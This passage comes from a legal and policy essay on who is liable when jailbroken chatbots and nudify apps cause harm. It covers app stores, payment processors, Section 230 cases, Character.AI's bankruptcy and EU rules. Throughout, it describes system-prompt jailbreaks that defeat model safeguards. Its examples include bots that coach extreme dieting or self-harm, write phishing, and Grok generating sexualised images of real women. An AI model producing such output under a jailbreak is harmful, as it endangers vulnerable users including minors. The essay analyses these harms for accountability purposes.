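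Searching for these apps takes little time or money. At half an hour per app, one person could have tested all 95 April results in about six working days. Apple's store even showed adverts for nudify apps as the top result for three of the search terms. Inattention is a likelier explanation for the stores' lack of vigilance than money, which the Tech Transparency Project suggests as a possible reason. The stores take up to 30% of sales inside apps, and the January apps had earned $117 million in total over their lifetimes, so the stores' share was at most about $35 million. Apple and Google each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

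Other investigators have found much the same thing. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 apps for swapping faces in photographs and could make nonconsensual nudes with 109 of them. Apple had earlier removed three apps that advertised this ability, but only after 404 Media sent it the links.

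Lawsuits, like press reports, can lead app stores to remove apps. Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, reported in July that Apple had removed several more nudify apps after legal action over their presence in the store. Moon (2026), in *Apple updates App Store rules to ensure it doesn't offer AI nudify*, reported that Apple changed its rules again in October. Publishers must now "proactively prevent" nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Apple also clarified its ban on apps that pass review and then reveal a harmful feature.

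Apple removes publishers on a large scale. By its own count, it closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse last year and kept more than 150,000 apps with safety problems out of the store. These figures don't show what share of bad apps its review misses.

### The dispute over Grok and X

In January 2026, users of the social network X repeatedly got xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. Three Democratic US senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps.

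Both apps stayed in both stores. X first limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers and later promised to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. According to MacRumors, Apple also threatened to remove Grok under rule 1.2, but did not announce this at the time.

By April, the Grok app was refusing the Tech Transparency Project's requests to undress women. Apple's threat may have contributed, as may bad publicity and investigations by Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general. Apple and Google had removed dozens of little-known apps that month with little fuss, but removing X would have cut off a huge number of people who had never used Grok to undress anyone, which makes the threat less believable.

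Fixing Grok's own app also didn't fix every app built on Grok. In Apple's store, the Tech Transparency Project found Uncensored AI, a small chat and photo app that told users it might send their pictures to xAI. The app produced a topless image on request. Its Tokyo-based publisher replied that he "had no idea" Grok could produce such extreme content and that he had tightened the moderation settings. He also changed the app's name and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+, but kept using Grok. Grok was apparently easier to misuse through another company's app than through xAI's own.

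### Companion apps and bot platforms

There seems to be no publicly known case of either store removing a major bot-hosting app because of the bots its users made. The closest case may be Talkie, a companion app that disappeared from Apple's US store in December 2024. Its owner, the Chinese company MiniMax, cited unspecified technical reasons.

Talkie was on Google Play in April 2026 with an age rating of 13 and up. When the Tech Transparency Project searched there for "AI NSFW", Talkie appeared as an advert among the top results. The app would not make a woman topless but did put her in a bikini. Kindroid, another companion app, did the same, and its maker said the filter was working exactly as designed.

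A more troubling app in Apple's store, Adult AI Chat, offered ready-made "companions", some of which looked like pre-teen or teenage girls. It also let users build a bot from a photograph of a real person and give it the personality of a "lover". The group left the app out of its total because it couldn't test whether the bots would undress. It didn't hold conversations with the bots in any of these apps, so its figures don't measure how often the stores carry bots that coach eating disorders or write malware. A reviewer could easily miss such bots, because their pictures and descriptions may look innocent.

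### Avoiding the stores

A platform removed from an app store can continue as a website. Apple recommends this in its guidelines, telling publishers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet". JanitorAI and Chub AI both work in a browser. App stores therefore have little influence over Chub, where Graphika found nearly all the sexualised underage characters it counted.

Publishers can also use other app marketplaces in the European Union and Japan, where Apple checks apps against only some of its rules. In the April 2026 guidelines, those rules didn't include the ban on pornography or the moderation duties in rule 1.2. Apple has since made clear that it will block apps that facilitate child exploitation from those marketplaces too.

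PocketGamer.biz's *Google is rolling out age verification on the Play Store* reports that Google has begun requiring users in some regions to prove they are 18 before downloading certain apps, ahead of child-safety laws in Texas, Utah and Louisiana. Such a check could keep a 14-year-old from installing a companion app, but they may still be able to open its website.

Being removed from an app store can still reduce a platform's revenue. Many people find new services by searching a store, and a phone app makes it easier to send notifications and sell subscriptions. A platform that depends on casual users, such as Character.AI, therefore has more reason to obey Apple than a site whose users already follow links from Reddit or Discord.

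### Payment companies

When someone subscribes inside an app, Apple or Google often handles the payment. A website usually needs a card processor, which connects it through a bank to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The networks set rules for the banks and can fine them, so the banks and processors press websites to comply. A processor worried about the risk can drop a site even if everything on it is legal.

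Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult websites to make sure the sites verify the age and consent of the people shown, review material before publishing it and deal with complaints promptly. These rules suit a video site better than a roleplay bot, because a fictional character has no identity documents to check and a platform can review a bot's instructions in advance but not the replies it will write later.

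Payment companies put strong pressure on Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and pictures. In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content to satisfy payment companies. In May its card processor cut it off anyway because it still allowed explicit AI-generated images. That month Civitai also banned models and images depicting real people, citing both new laws and payment companies. No court had ordered either ban.

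But Civitai stayed online and accepted other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency. Its users also lost some legal material along with the abusive material. In July 2025, itch.io, a store for independent games, similarly hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them under pressure from payment companies, so creators of harmless games lost customers because of a dispute about other people's work.

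Pressure from payment companies would affect some bot platforms more than others. A platform that sells subscriptions could lose most of its income within days. On an own-key platform, users pay OpenRouter or another model supplier directly, so the site that hosts the jailbreak has less card revenue to lose. Cutting off payments also has little effect on a creator who publishes bots for free.

### Web hosts

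A web host rents out the servers a site runs on. Other companies register the site's address or protect the site from attacks that would knock it offline. Any of them can pass on a complaint, demand that the platform remove a bot, or withdraw service. They don't usually read what their customers store, so they generally learn about a bad bot only when someone reports it.

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores over violent posts, and Amazon stopped hosting its site. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host. Apple readmitted the app in May, after Parler agreed to hide some posts in its iPhone app that people could still read on its website.

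A bot platform could respond in the same way, by hiding its worst bots from its iPhone app and leaving them on its website. Even if it lost its web host and went offline for good, downloaded copies of its character cards would still circulate.

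## Who is liable under United States law?

People harmed by a bot usually have to sue for compensation, because removing the platform's app or cutting off its payments doesn't compensate them. No American court seems to have decided who is liable for what a jailbroken bot writes on a wrapper platform, so lawyers have to argue from cases about car software, scam adverts, social media and Character.AI, most of which ended or stalled before trial. Even a sympathetic victim can end up with nothing because Section 230 blocks the claim, the harm is too remote from what the company did, or the company has no money.

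### Section 230's three-part test

The Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New York, uses a common version of the test. Section 230 protects a defendant if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes almost any website or app;
2. the information at issue came from somebody else, whom the statute calls an "information content provider"; and
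3. the victim is in effect suing the defendant for having published or said it.

An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Several people can therefore be providers of the same text, and a defendant who is one of them loses the protection. In the Second Circuit, a defendant who helps develop someone else's content is a provider of it only if they directly and materially contributed to what made it unlawful.

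A wrapper platform like Poe easily meets the first part. Whether it meets the second depends on the victim's claim. The bot's creator wrote its name, description and system prompt, so a claim that Poe should have deleted the bot concerns someone else's information and treats Poe as its publisher. Section 230 probably blocks that claim, even if users reported the bot several times. Chub AI is in a similar position when someone downloads a character card and runs it in SillyTavern, because Chub takes no part in the chat.

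A claim about the bot's reply is harder to block, because the creator didn't write the reply. Poe could still argue that the reply was provided by the company whose model generated it. The victim would answer that Poe combined the prompt with the model and sold the result. Chub can't use Poe's argument for replies from the open-weight models it runs itself.

The model developer probably meets the first part too, because it gives many customers access to its servers. But its own model generated the reply, so it has to argue that the creator and the user provided the content. A company that only releases an open-weight model may not be providing a service when a stranger runs it. It might then have no Section 230 defence, although the victim would also find it harder to blame the company for the harm.

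The bot creator has the weakest defence. Section 230 protects users as well as companies, but not for what they write themselves. A creator who writes a system prompt instructing the bot to praise fasting is at least partly responsible for a reply that does so. Someone who reposts another person's character card unchanged has a stronger defence.

Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law, so a platform that hosts illegal sexual material involving children can still face federal prosecution, and so can the person who wrote the bot's instructions. It doesn't limit intellectual property law either, so a film studio could still sue over a copied character.

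### Who provides a bot's reply?

Suppose a creator instructs a bot to encourage extreme dieting. A user tells it that she hasn't eaten for two days, and it replies that dinner would ruin her progress. The model generated the wording of that reply itself, based on the creator's aim and the facts the user gave.

The argument that a model is a neutral tool relies on older cases about search, recommendations and advertising software. Courts have often protected software that works the same way for lawful and unlawful users, even when the company knew some users were breaking the law. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that the same reasoning should apply to generative AI because its output depends on what the user asks for.

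This argument fits a jailbroken bot better than an ordinary one, because the developer trained the model to refuse and the creator wrote instructions to defeat that training. If the reply is unlawful, the creator is the person who tried to make it unlawful.

The opposing argument is that a recommendation system selects existing text, while a chatbot writes new text. On this view, the developer materially contributes to an unlawful reply because its model supplies the unlawful words. The creator may have contributed too, but that doesn't help the developer, since the statute allows for more than one provider.

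Evidence about how the model behaves without the bot's instructions could help a court decide who is liable. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, plain GPT-4 usually broke the rules when the custom GPT did. In such cases, the developer can hardly claim that the creator's instructions caused the violation. The developer has a much better case if the plain model refuses and the bot complies.

#### EZ Lynk and the platform's role

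EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a car, along with an app and online storage. Outside technicians use the company's free software to write "tunes", which reprogram the car's computer. Many of these, called "delete tunes", disable the car's emissions controls. The federal government sued EZ Lynk under the Clean Air Act, and a trial judge dismissed the case because other people had written the tunes.

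The Second Circuit revived the government's case against EZ Lynk in August 2025. According to the government, EZ Lynk had given two makers of delete tunes early access to its system, and one of them helped run EZ Lynk's Facebook group. The judges thought one could infer from this that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers and worked with them to make the tunes available, which would mean it wasn't a neutral intermediary.

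Like EZ Lynk, a bot platform provides a creation tool and storage, which outsiders use to get around a manufacturer's safeguards. But the ruling depended on EZ Lynk's alleged collaboration with particular creators. A platform that gives everyone the same box for a system prompt has done less than that, but it would look much more like EZ Lynk if its staff invited well-known jailbreakers to join or helped them repair bots that had started refusing requests.

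Even that distinction may be hard to apply. In Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, law professor Eric Goldman objects that all app stores work with outside developers to ensure that apps are compatible. He doubts that the judges meant to remove Section 230 protection from all of them. The judges also decided only that the government's allegations, if true, defeated the defence at that stage, so EZ Lynk could still win after both sides produce evidence.

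The ruling also affects how a victim might prove what a company knew. EZ Lynk's support staff had allegedly helped drivers with delete tunes, and its representatives had "loved" posts about them. For the Clean Air Act claim, the judges attributed these employees' knowledge to the company. If a bot platform's support staff answered questions about jailbreaks, the platform may not be able to claim it didn't know about them, even if its executives never saw the messages.

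#### Bouck and the model's words

*Bouck v. Meta* (2026) comes closer to deciding who wrote a generated reply. Investors sued Meta over Facebook adverts for a stock scam. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that can generate new text and images from an advertiser's message. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and the scammers had provided the offending content.

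In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He gave the hypothetical example of a scammer who asks for an advert promising huge weekly returns, to which the tool adds a line about living from paycheck to paycheck. He wrote that although the scammer had inspired the line, it was "still the creation of Meta" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026).

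The same day, Seeborg decided a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in Meta's favour. Those plaintiffs complained about how Meta targeted and amplified the adverts, and he considered the targeting tools "content neutral", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. So in his view, Section 230 can protect Meta when it chooses who sees a scammer's advert, but not when its AI writes part of the advert.

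Baran and colleagues point out that this matters for more than Section 230. If a company only contributes to someone else's wrongdoing, the victim often has to prove that the company knew about it, but some claims require no such proof if the company created the unlawful content itself. A developer that receives millions of messages a day would much rather defend against a claim that requires proof of knowledge.

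In cases about jailbroken bots, *Bouck* is probably a bigger threat to model developers than to wrapper platforms. Meta ran both the platform and the AI, so Seeborg didn't have to decide which of two companies had created the text. Poe can argue that Anthropic created a reply from Claude, while Anthropic can only point to the people who prompted its model.

However, the decision carries limited weight. It came from one trial judge who had to assume the investors' allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow it. The court later dismissed the investors' case, in June, because federal securities law pre-empted it, according to bubbles.town's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

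Other rulings suggest a similar distinction between handling content and writing it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which X kept its Section 230 protection even though it used AI to moderate posts. A bot platform therefore shouldn't lose protection just for using a model to screen bots. But in another 2024 case, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia denied TikTok protection for recommending a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a child. If other courts follow that ruling, a platform could face claims for promoting a jailbroken bot on its home page, even if Section 230 protects it from claims for hosting the bot.

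A court is more likely to treat a newly generated reply as partly the developer's own than as entirely someone else's. The argument that the model is a neutral tool is strongest when the bot's creator dictates the harmful text and the model only repeats it, and weakest when the creator sets a general personality and the model generates harmful advice the creator didn't specify.

### The cost of a defence that comes late

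Section 230 helps a small platform most when it ends a lawsuit early. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) made an early end less certain. The case belongs to a group of thousands of lawsuits over allegedly addictive social media. A trial judge had let many of the claims continue, and Meta tried to appeal immediately, arguing that Section 230 should spare it from a trial.

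On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to hear the appeal. The judges held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. A company that loses its Section 230 argument early in a case therefore usually has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. By then it may have paid for years of document searches, for expert witnesses and perhaps for a trial.

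The decision didn't narrow the claims that Section 230 blocks, and a judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start. But Cope (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the decision will hurt small services most, because they lack Meta's money, and that it encourages them to remove lawful speech. A small bot platform might settle a claim it would have won, or ban every romance bot to avoid another claim.

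The Ninth Circuit also restated a test under which Section 230 blocks a claim if the defendant could meet the alleged duty only by monitoring other people's content. The test is therefore an obstacle to a victim's claim that Poe should have reviewed its bots, but not to a claim that Poe misled parents about its age checks, because the second claim concerns what Poe itself said and did.

Congress passed Section 230 partly because courts had held that services that voluntarily removed some posts were liable for the ones they missed. So for claims that Section 230 covers, a platform shouldn't be worse off for having tested its bots. But if Section 230 doesn't cover the bot's replies, a victim could use the test results to show that the platform knew of the danger and left the bot online.

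### When someone else commits the crime

A victim who gets past Section 230 still has to show that the defendant caused the harm. New York's highest court considered this requirement on November 23, 2026, in lawsuits over the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting, in which a racist gunman killed ten Black people. Survivors and relatives accused social media companies of designing addictive platforms that helped to radicalise him. The court voted four to three to uphold the dismissal of all the claims (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, Associated Press).

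The majority held that the shooting was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit had designed their platforms, and it didn't rely on Section 230 for these defendants. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points to a footnote that limits this reasoning to the unusual facts of the case, in which the platforms had allegedly harmed the shooter, who then harmed the plaintiffs. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, thought young users could plausibly sue over damage to their own mental health.

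The person an eating-disorder bot harms is usually its user, so the Buffalo ruling wouldn't block a claim by that user. The ruling is a bigger problem for the victim of an attack that someone planned with a bot's help. A company would argue that the attacker's decision broke the chain of causation.

Phishing falls in between. A criminal has to send the email, but a criminal using a bot called "phishing assistant" to steal money is not extraordinary. The theft is easier to foresee from the bot's purpose than a mass shooting is from the design of a video site. The model developer may see only one request among millions, so it could still argue that it had no reason to expect this particular theft.

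### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

The most important American case about a companion bot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI bot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She argued that the app was defectively designed, that the company failed to warn users of its dangers, and that the defendants were negligent.

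Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on free-speech grounds. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She declined to hold at that stage that the bot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as inadequate age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The company didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion, so the ruling doesn't settle who provides a bot's reply.

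Product liability is attractive to victims because they may not have to prove carelessness, though they do have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. For a negligence claim, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A platform that could have tested a bot for about a cent would struggle to argue that testing was too expensive.

A victim of a jailbroken bot therefore has a better chance suing over features of the platform, such as missing warnings, poor age checks or the lack of any response when a user mentions suicide, than over its failure to remove the bot, because removing it resembles a publisher's duty, which Section 230 covers. The platform will argue that the victim has only relabelled a complaint about the conversation. The more the harm came from the bot's particular words, the more convincing this argument becomes.

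#### Google as a supplier

Garcia's claims against Google are the nearest precedent for suing a model developer whose customer ran the bot. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that Google was liable as the maker of a component and had contributed technology, staff and money.

A component supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it plays a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration makes the product defective. Conway ruled that Garcia had alleged enough about Google's involvement for the claim to proceed.

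Anthropic's relationship with Poe is probably more distant. A developer that sells the same API to thousands of customers doesn't usually help design each customer's app. The victim would have to show either that the developer did help design the app, or that the model was defective when the developer supplied it. For example, the model might have abandoned its safeguards whenever a system prompt called the conversation fiction.

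A victim might use the audit by Steel and colleagues to argue that a model was defective. Far fewer attacks succeeded against Claude than against ChatGPT or Gemini, so a more resistant model was evidently possible. The developer could reply that the audit didn't test jailbreaks hidden in a system prompt, and that stricter models may refuse more innocent requests. No model can resist every attack, so one successful jailbreak wouldn't by itself prove a defect.

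The rule about integration could discourage developers from helping their customers. When OpenAI pressed Latitude to filter AI Dungeon, it became more involved in how the game worked. If players had sued over the filter, they could have cited this involvement as evidence that OpenAI helped design the product. A court might equally have seen it as a sensible attempt to prevent harm, but a cautious lawyer could advise a developer to stay out of its customers' design decisions.

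Conway also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires that the defendant knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped with it. Garcia alleged that Google knew about the dangers and still supplied essential computing services.

Most API suppliers would be harder to sue for aiding. Crowell & Moring describe a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court unanimously found Twitter not liable for an ISIS attack. Twitter's algorithms had treated ISIS content like any other content. A developer that sells the same service to everyone can make a similar argument. Its position is weaker if it keeps supplying the model after receiving evidence about a particular bot, as may have happened when Lin and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Anthropic.

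Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was responsible. Conway's ruling remains useful to other victims, but it is one trial judge's view of what Garcia's allegations would mean if they were true.

#### Kentucky's suit

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies the same month, mainly under consumer protection law. In this kind of claim, the state can argue that the company misled the public about its product's safety, without having to show that a particular bot injured a particular child.

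Dozens of other states later made the same accusation in the company's bankruptcy case, writing that it had marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment while knowing of serious risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Citing Kentucky's complaint, they said Character.AI had more than 21.6 million US accounts.

Legal claims about a company's marketing largely avoid the argument over who wrote the bot's reply, because the company wrote its own adverts. These claims are easier to bring against a site that promises careful moderation and doesn't provide it than against one that openly advertises "uncensored" characters, because the second site has made fewer promises, even though it may be more dangerous.

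### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells its business under court supervision. The filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue to enforce their laws, but they can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. The pause doesn't normally protect other defendants, such as Google, so an injured family has much more reason to pursue a solvent supplier.

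The company then auctioned its assets. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with an offer of over $32 million in "cash and other valuable consideration", according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain legal claims the company owns.

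Together, the bids come to more than $52 million, which may not be enough to pay everyone. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million, a minimum that may not include the full value of pending lawsuits. The company also has to pay the costs of the bankruptcy and any secured lenders before it pays ordinary creditors, a group that normally includes injured users.

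Suppose $20 million is left for ordinary creditors whose valid claims total $80 million. Each would receive 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim would get $1 million. Insurance might pay more, but only if the company had a policy covering this kind of harm.

Families who settled in January may be better off, depending on when they were paid. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made to ordinary creditors in the 90 days before it filed. Payments made before mid-July fall outside that period. A family still waiting for an instalment in October would probably have to claim it alongside the other creditors.

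The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with old claims will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. The characters will move to the buyer along with the adult users' accounts and chat histories. A harmful bot could therefore remain available after the sale, while claims over its past conversations remain with the bankrupt company. The buyer would still be responsible for its own conduct after the sale.

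The sale is not yet final. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block it over the privacy of children's conversations. Character.AI has since announced that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to Smirks and Pangs. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the models could still be a problem if the company trained them on data it had no right to use. The court plans to hear the matter on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete both deals around December 31.

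Bankruptcy would also weaken the indemnities described earlier. If a wrapper platform promised to cover Anthropic's legal costs and then went bankrupt, Anthropic would usually be an ordinary creditor.

### Whom chatbot laws name as the operator

State companion-bot laws avoid some of these arguments by giving duties to an "operator". California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. That definition fits a site like Character.AI or JanitorAI much better than it fits a hobbyist who writes one bot. It doesn't depend on who trained the model or who supplied the API key, so a platform can't avoid the law merely by asking users to bring their own keys.

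A developer that only sells an API to the platform is probably not the operator, but it can be an operator when it offers a companion service directly to the public. A general service like Poe could also fall under the law if its bots can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, covers anyone who "operates for or provides" an AI companion to a user. This broader wording most naturally means the platform, but a lawyer could argue that someone who publishes a companion bot also provides it. However, New York defines a companion more narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue. Many roleplay bots may not do all three.

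Both laws require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in certain circumstances, to tell users that they are talking to an AI. California adds protections for users known to be minors, including reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images. Neither law requires operators to find and remove every jailbroken bot, and neither would normally cover a bot that writes malware, for instance.

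The laws also differ in who can enforce them. In California, an injured person can sue under SB 243 for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A family there would have to rely on the state or bring a different kind of claim.

Operators may argue that Section 230 overrides these laws, since it pre-empts conflicting state laws. That argument looks weak against a duty to disclose that a bot is an AI, because the operator can comply without reviewing anything a creator wrote. It would be stronger against a state law that made platforms check every bot before publication.

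Another California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law could apply to the developer, the platform and the bot creator. But it doesn't make any of them automatically liable, and each can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or that someone else was at fault.

In Congress, two bills from 2025 would assign responsibility more directly, though neither seems to have become law.

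| Measure | Status | Who is responsible | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Whoever makes a companion platform available | Requires disclosure, a suicide procedure and protections for minors |
| New York companion law | In force | Whoever operates or provides an AI companion | Requires disclosure and a suicide procedure |
| GUARD Act | Federal bill | Whoever owns, operates or makes available a chatbot | Would require age checks and ban companions for minors |
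| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill | Developers and, in some cases, deployers | Would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law |

The AI LEAD Act would matter most for jailbroken bots. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers over defective design or a failure to warn. A deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates the system, could be liable like a developer if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. A platform could argue that adding a system prompt does not change the model, but the author of a jailbreak would find it harder to deny intentional misuse.

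## Who is liable under European, British and Australian rules?

Like the American companion-bot laws, the rules in the European Union, Britain and Australia put most duties on whoever runs the service. They differ more on the model developer's duties and on whether an injured person can sue.

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a "recovery coach" bot on a platform like Poe. Its hidden instructions contain a jailbreak and tell it to praise users who hurt themselves. The bot runs on a model that the platform pays a US developer to use. A 16-year-old girl talks to the bot for a month and injures herself badly enough to need hospital treatment. Who should have stopped the bot, and who has to compensate her, depends on where she lives.

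### The European Union's safe harbour

The safe harbour in the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers "information provided by a recipient of the service", which here means a user. A host loses this protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. In a claim for damages, it can also lose the protection if it knows facts that make the illegality obvious.

The hobbyist supplied the bot's name, description and system prompt, so the safe harbour covers the platform for storing them until it learns of a problem. Every host, however small, must give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. The girl's parents could therefore end the platform's protection with one report that meets this standard. Such a report usually wouldn't affect a Section 230 defence.

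The DSA bars governments from making hosts monitor everything their users do. A host also doesn't lose its safe harbour merely because it chose to look for illegal content, so a platform can test all its bots without risking that protection, provided it removes the illegal ones it finds.

The parents' main problem is that the bot may not be illegal. Content is illegal under the DSA only if it breaks another EU or national law. In France and Italy, inciting someone to suicide can be a crime, but generally only if a suicide or an attempt follows. The EU has no general offence of encouraging self-harm, so a platform that would have to act on a report in one country might not have to in another.

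The DSA also requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to keep them safe, whether or not the content is illegal. A character site that lets anyone register and promotes a self-harm bot on its home page would struggle to meet that standard. But the duty doesn't apply to companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, which probably exempts many hobbyist sites. National regulators can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the DSA, and users can seek compensation for harm the breach caused them.

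#### Whose information is the reply?

It is less clear whether the safe harbour covers what the bot wrote to the girl, since no user wrote the replies. EU legislators largely settled the DSA's text before ChatGPT came out, and the text doesn't address this question.

The EU's Court of Justice has long protected hosts whose role is technical, automatic and passive. The platform would argue that its role fits this description because its software automatically turns users' input into output. But in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) the court held that eBay could lose protection for sellers' listings if it had helped to optimise or promote them. A platform that chooses a model, pays for it and sells access to its replies has arguably done more than that.

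Two German courts have treated a chatbot's output as the responsibility of the company that runs it. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI over a false claim Grok generated about a campaign group. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for song lyrics ChatGPT reproduced.

Neither case involved a stranger's jailbreak. The Munich court stressed that simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics. The platform could argue that a long system prompt written to defeat the model's safeguards is very different, and that the hobbyist therefore determined the reply. The argument is reasonable, but it helps the model developer about as much as the platform. I think a European court would probably protect the platform from liability for storing the bot, but be much less willing to protect it from liability for the replies.

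Even if the platform loses the safe harbour, the girl still needs a law that makes someone pay.

### The AI Act and the effect of a system prompt

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to different companies in the chain. The US developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The platform is a downstream provider because it builds a chat service on that model and offers it under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

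The developer has to document its model and tell downstream providers what the model can and can't do. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also test it for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Systemic risks are large-scale, such as help with biological weapons, so one self-harm bot wouldn't normally count as one. Evidence that anyone can jailbreak the model in a few minutes might.

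The platform's main duty under the act is to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. That wouldn't have helped the girl much if she already knew.

Writing a system prompt can't make the hobbyist the provider of a new model. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A system prompt involves no training, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

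A prompt could more easily change who counts as the provider of an AI *system*, meaning the finished product built around a model. Someone who gives a general chatbot a new purpose that the act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, takes on the provider's duties, but a self-harm coach isn't on the high-risk list. The hobbyist could also become a provider by putting the bot on the market under their own name, but only if they supplied it as a commercial activity. A person who publishes a free bot for fun is probably neither a provider nor a deployer, though it is less clear whether the same is true of a Poe creator who charges for each message.

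The 2026 "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology law, changed little of this and left the distinction between providers and deployers unchanged. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply in August 2026 and now start in December 2027 or later. The deal that negotiators reached in May also added a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

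The act's older bans could matter more here. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A bot that coaches a troubled teenager to injure herself fits that description fairly well. The platform would reply that it offered a general chat service and a user misused it. There doesn't seem to be a decision on this, but fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover give platforms a reason to take the risk seriously.

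Those fines would go to the authorities. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims of AI sue, but withdrew it in 2025. The girl would have to rely mainly on product liability law for compensation.

### Suing over a defective bot in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It works through national laws, so the details will vary. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old rules, which dated from 1985, covered software. The new directive expressly covers software, even when the customer only uses it over the internet.

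The girl wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She would have to prove that:

1. the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect;
2. she suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers; and
3. the defect caused the damage.

She can claim for physical injuries and medically recognised harm to her mental health, but not for purely financial losses. Someone who loses their savings to a phishing email written by a jailbroken bot would have to bring a different kind of claim.

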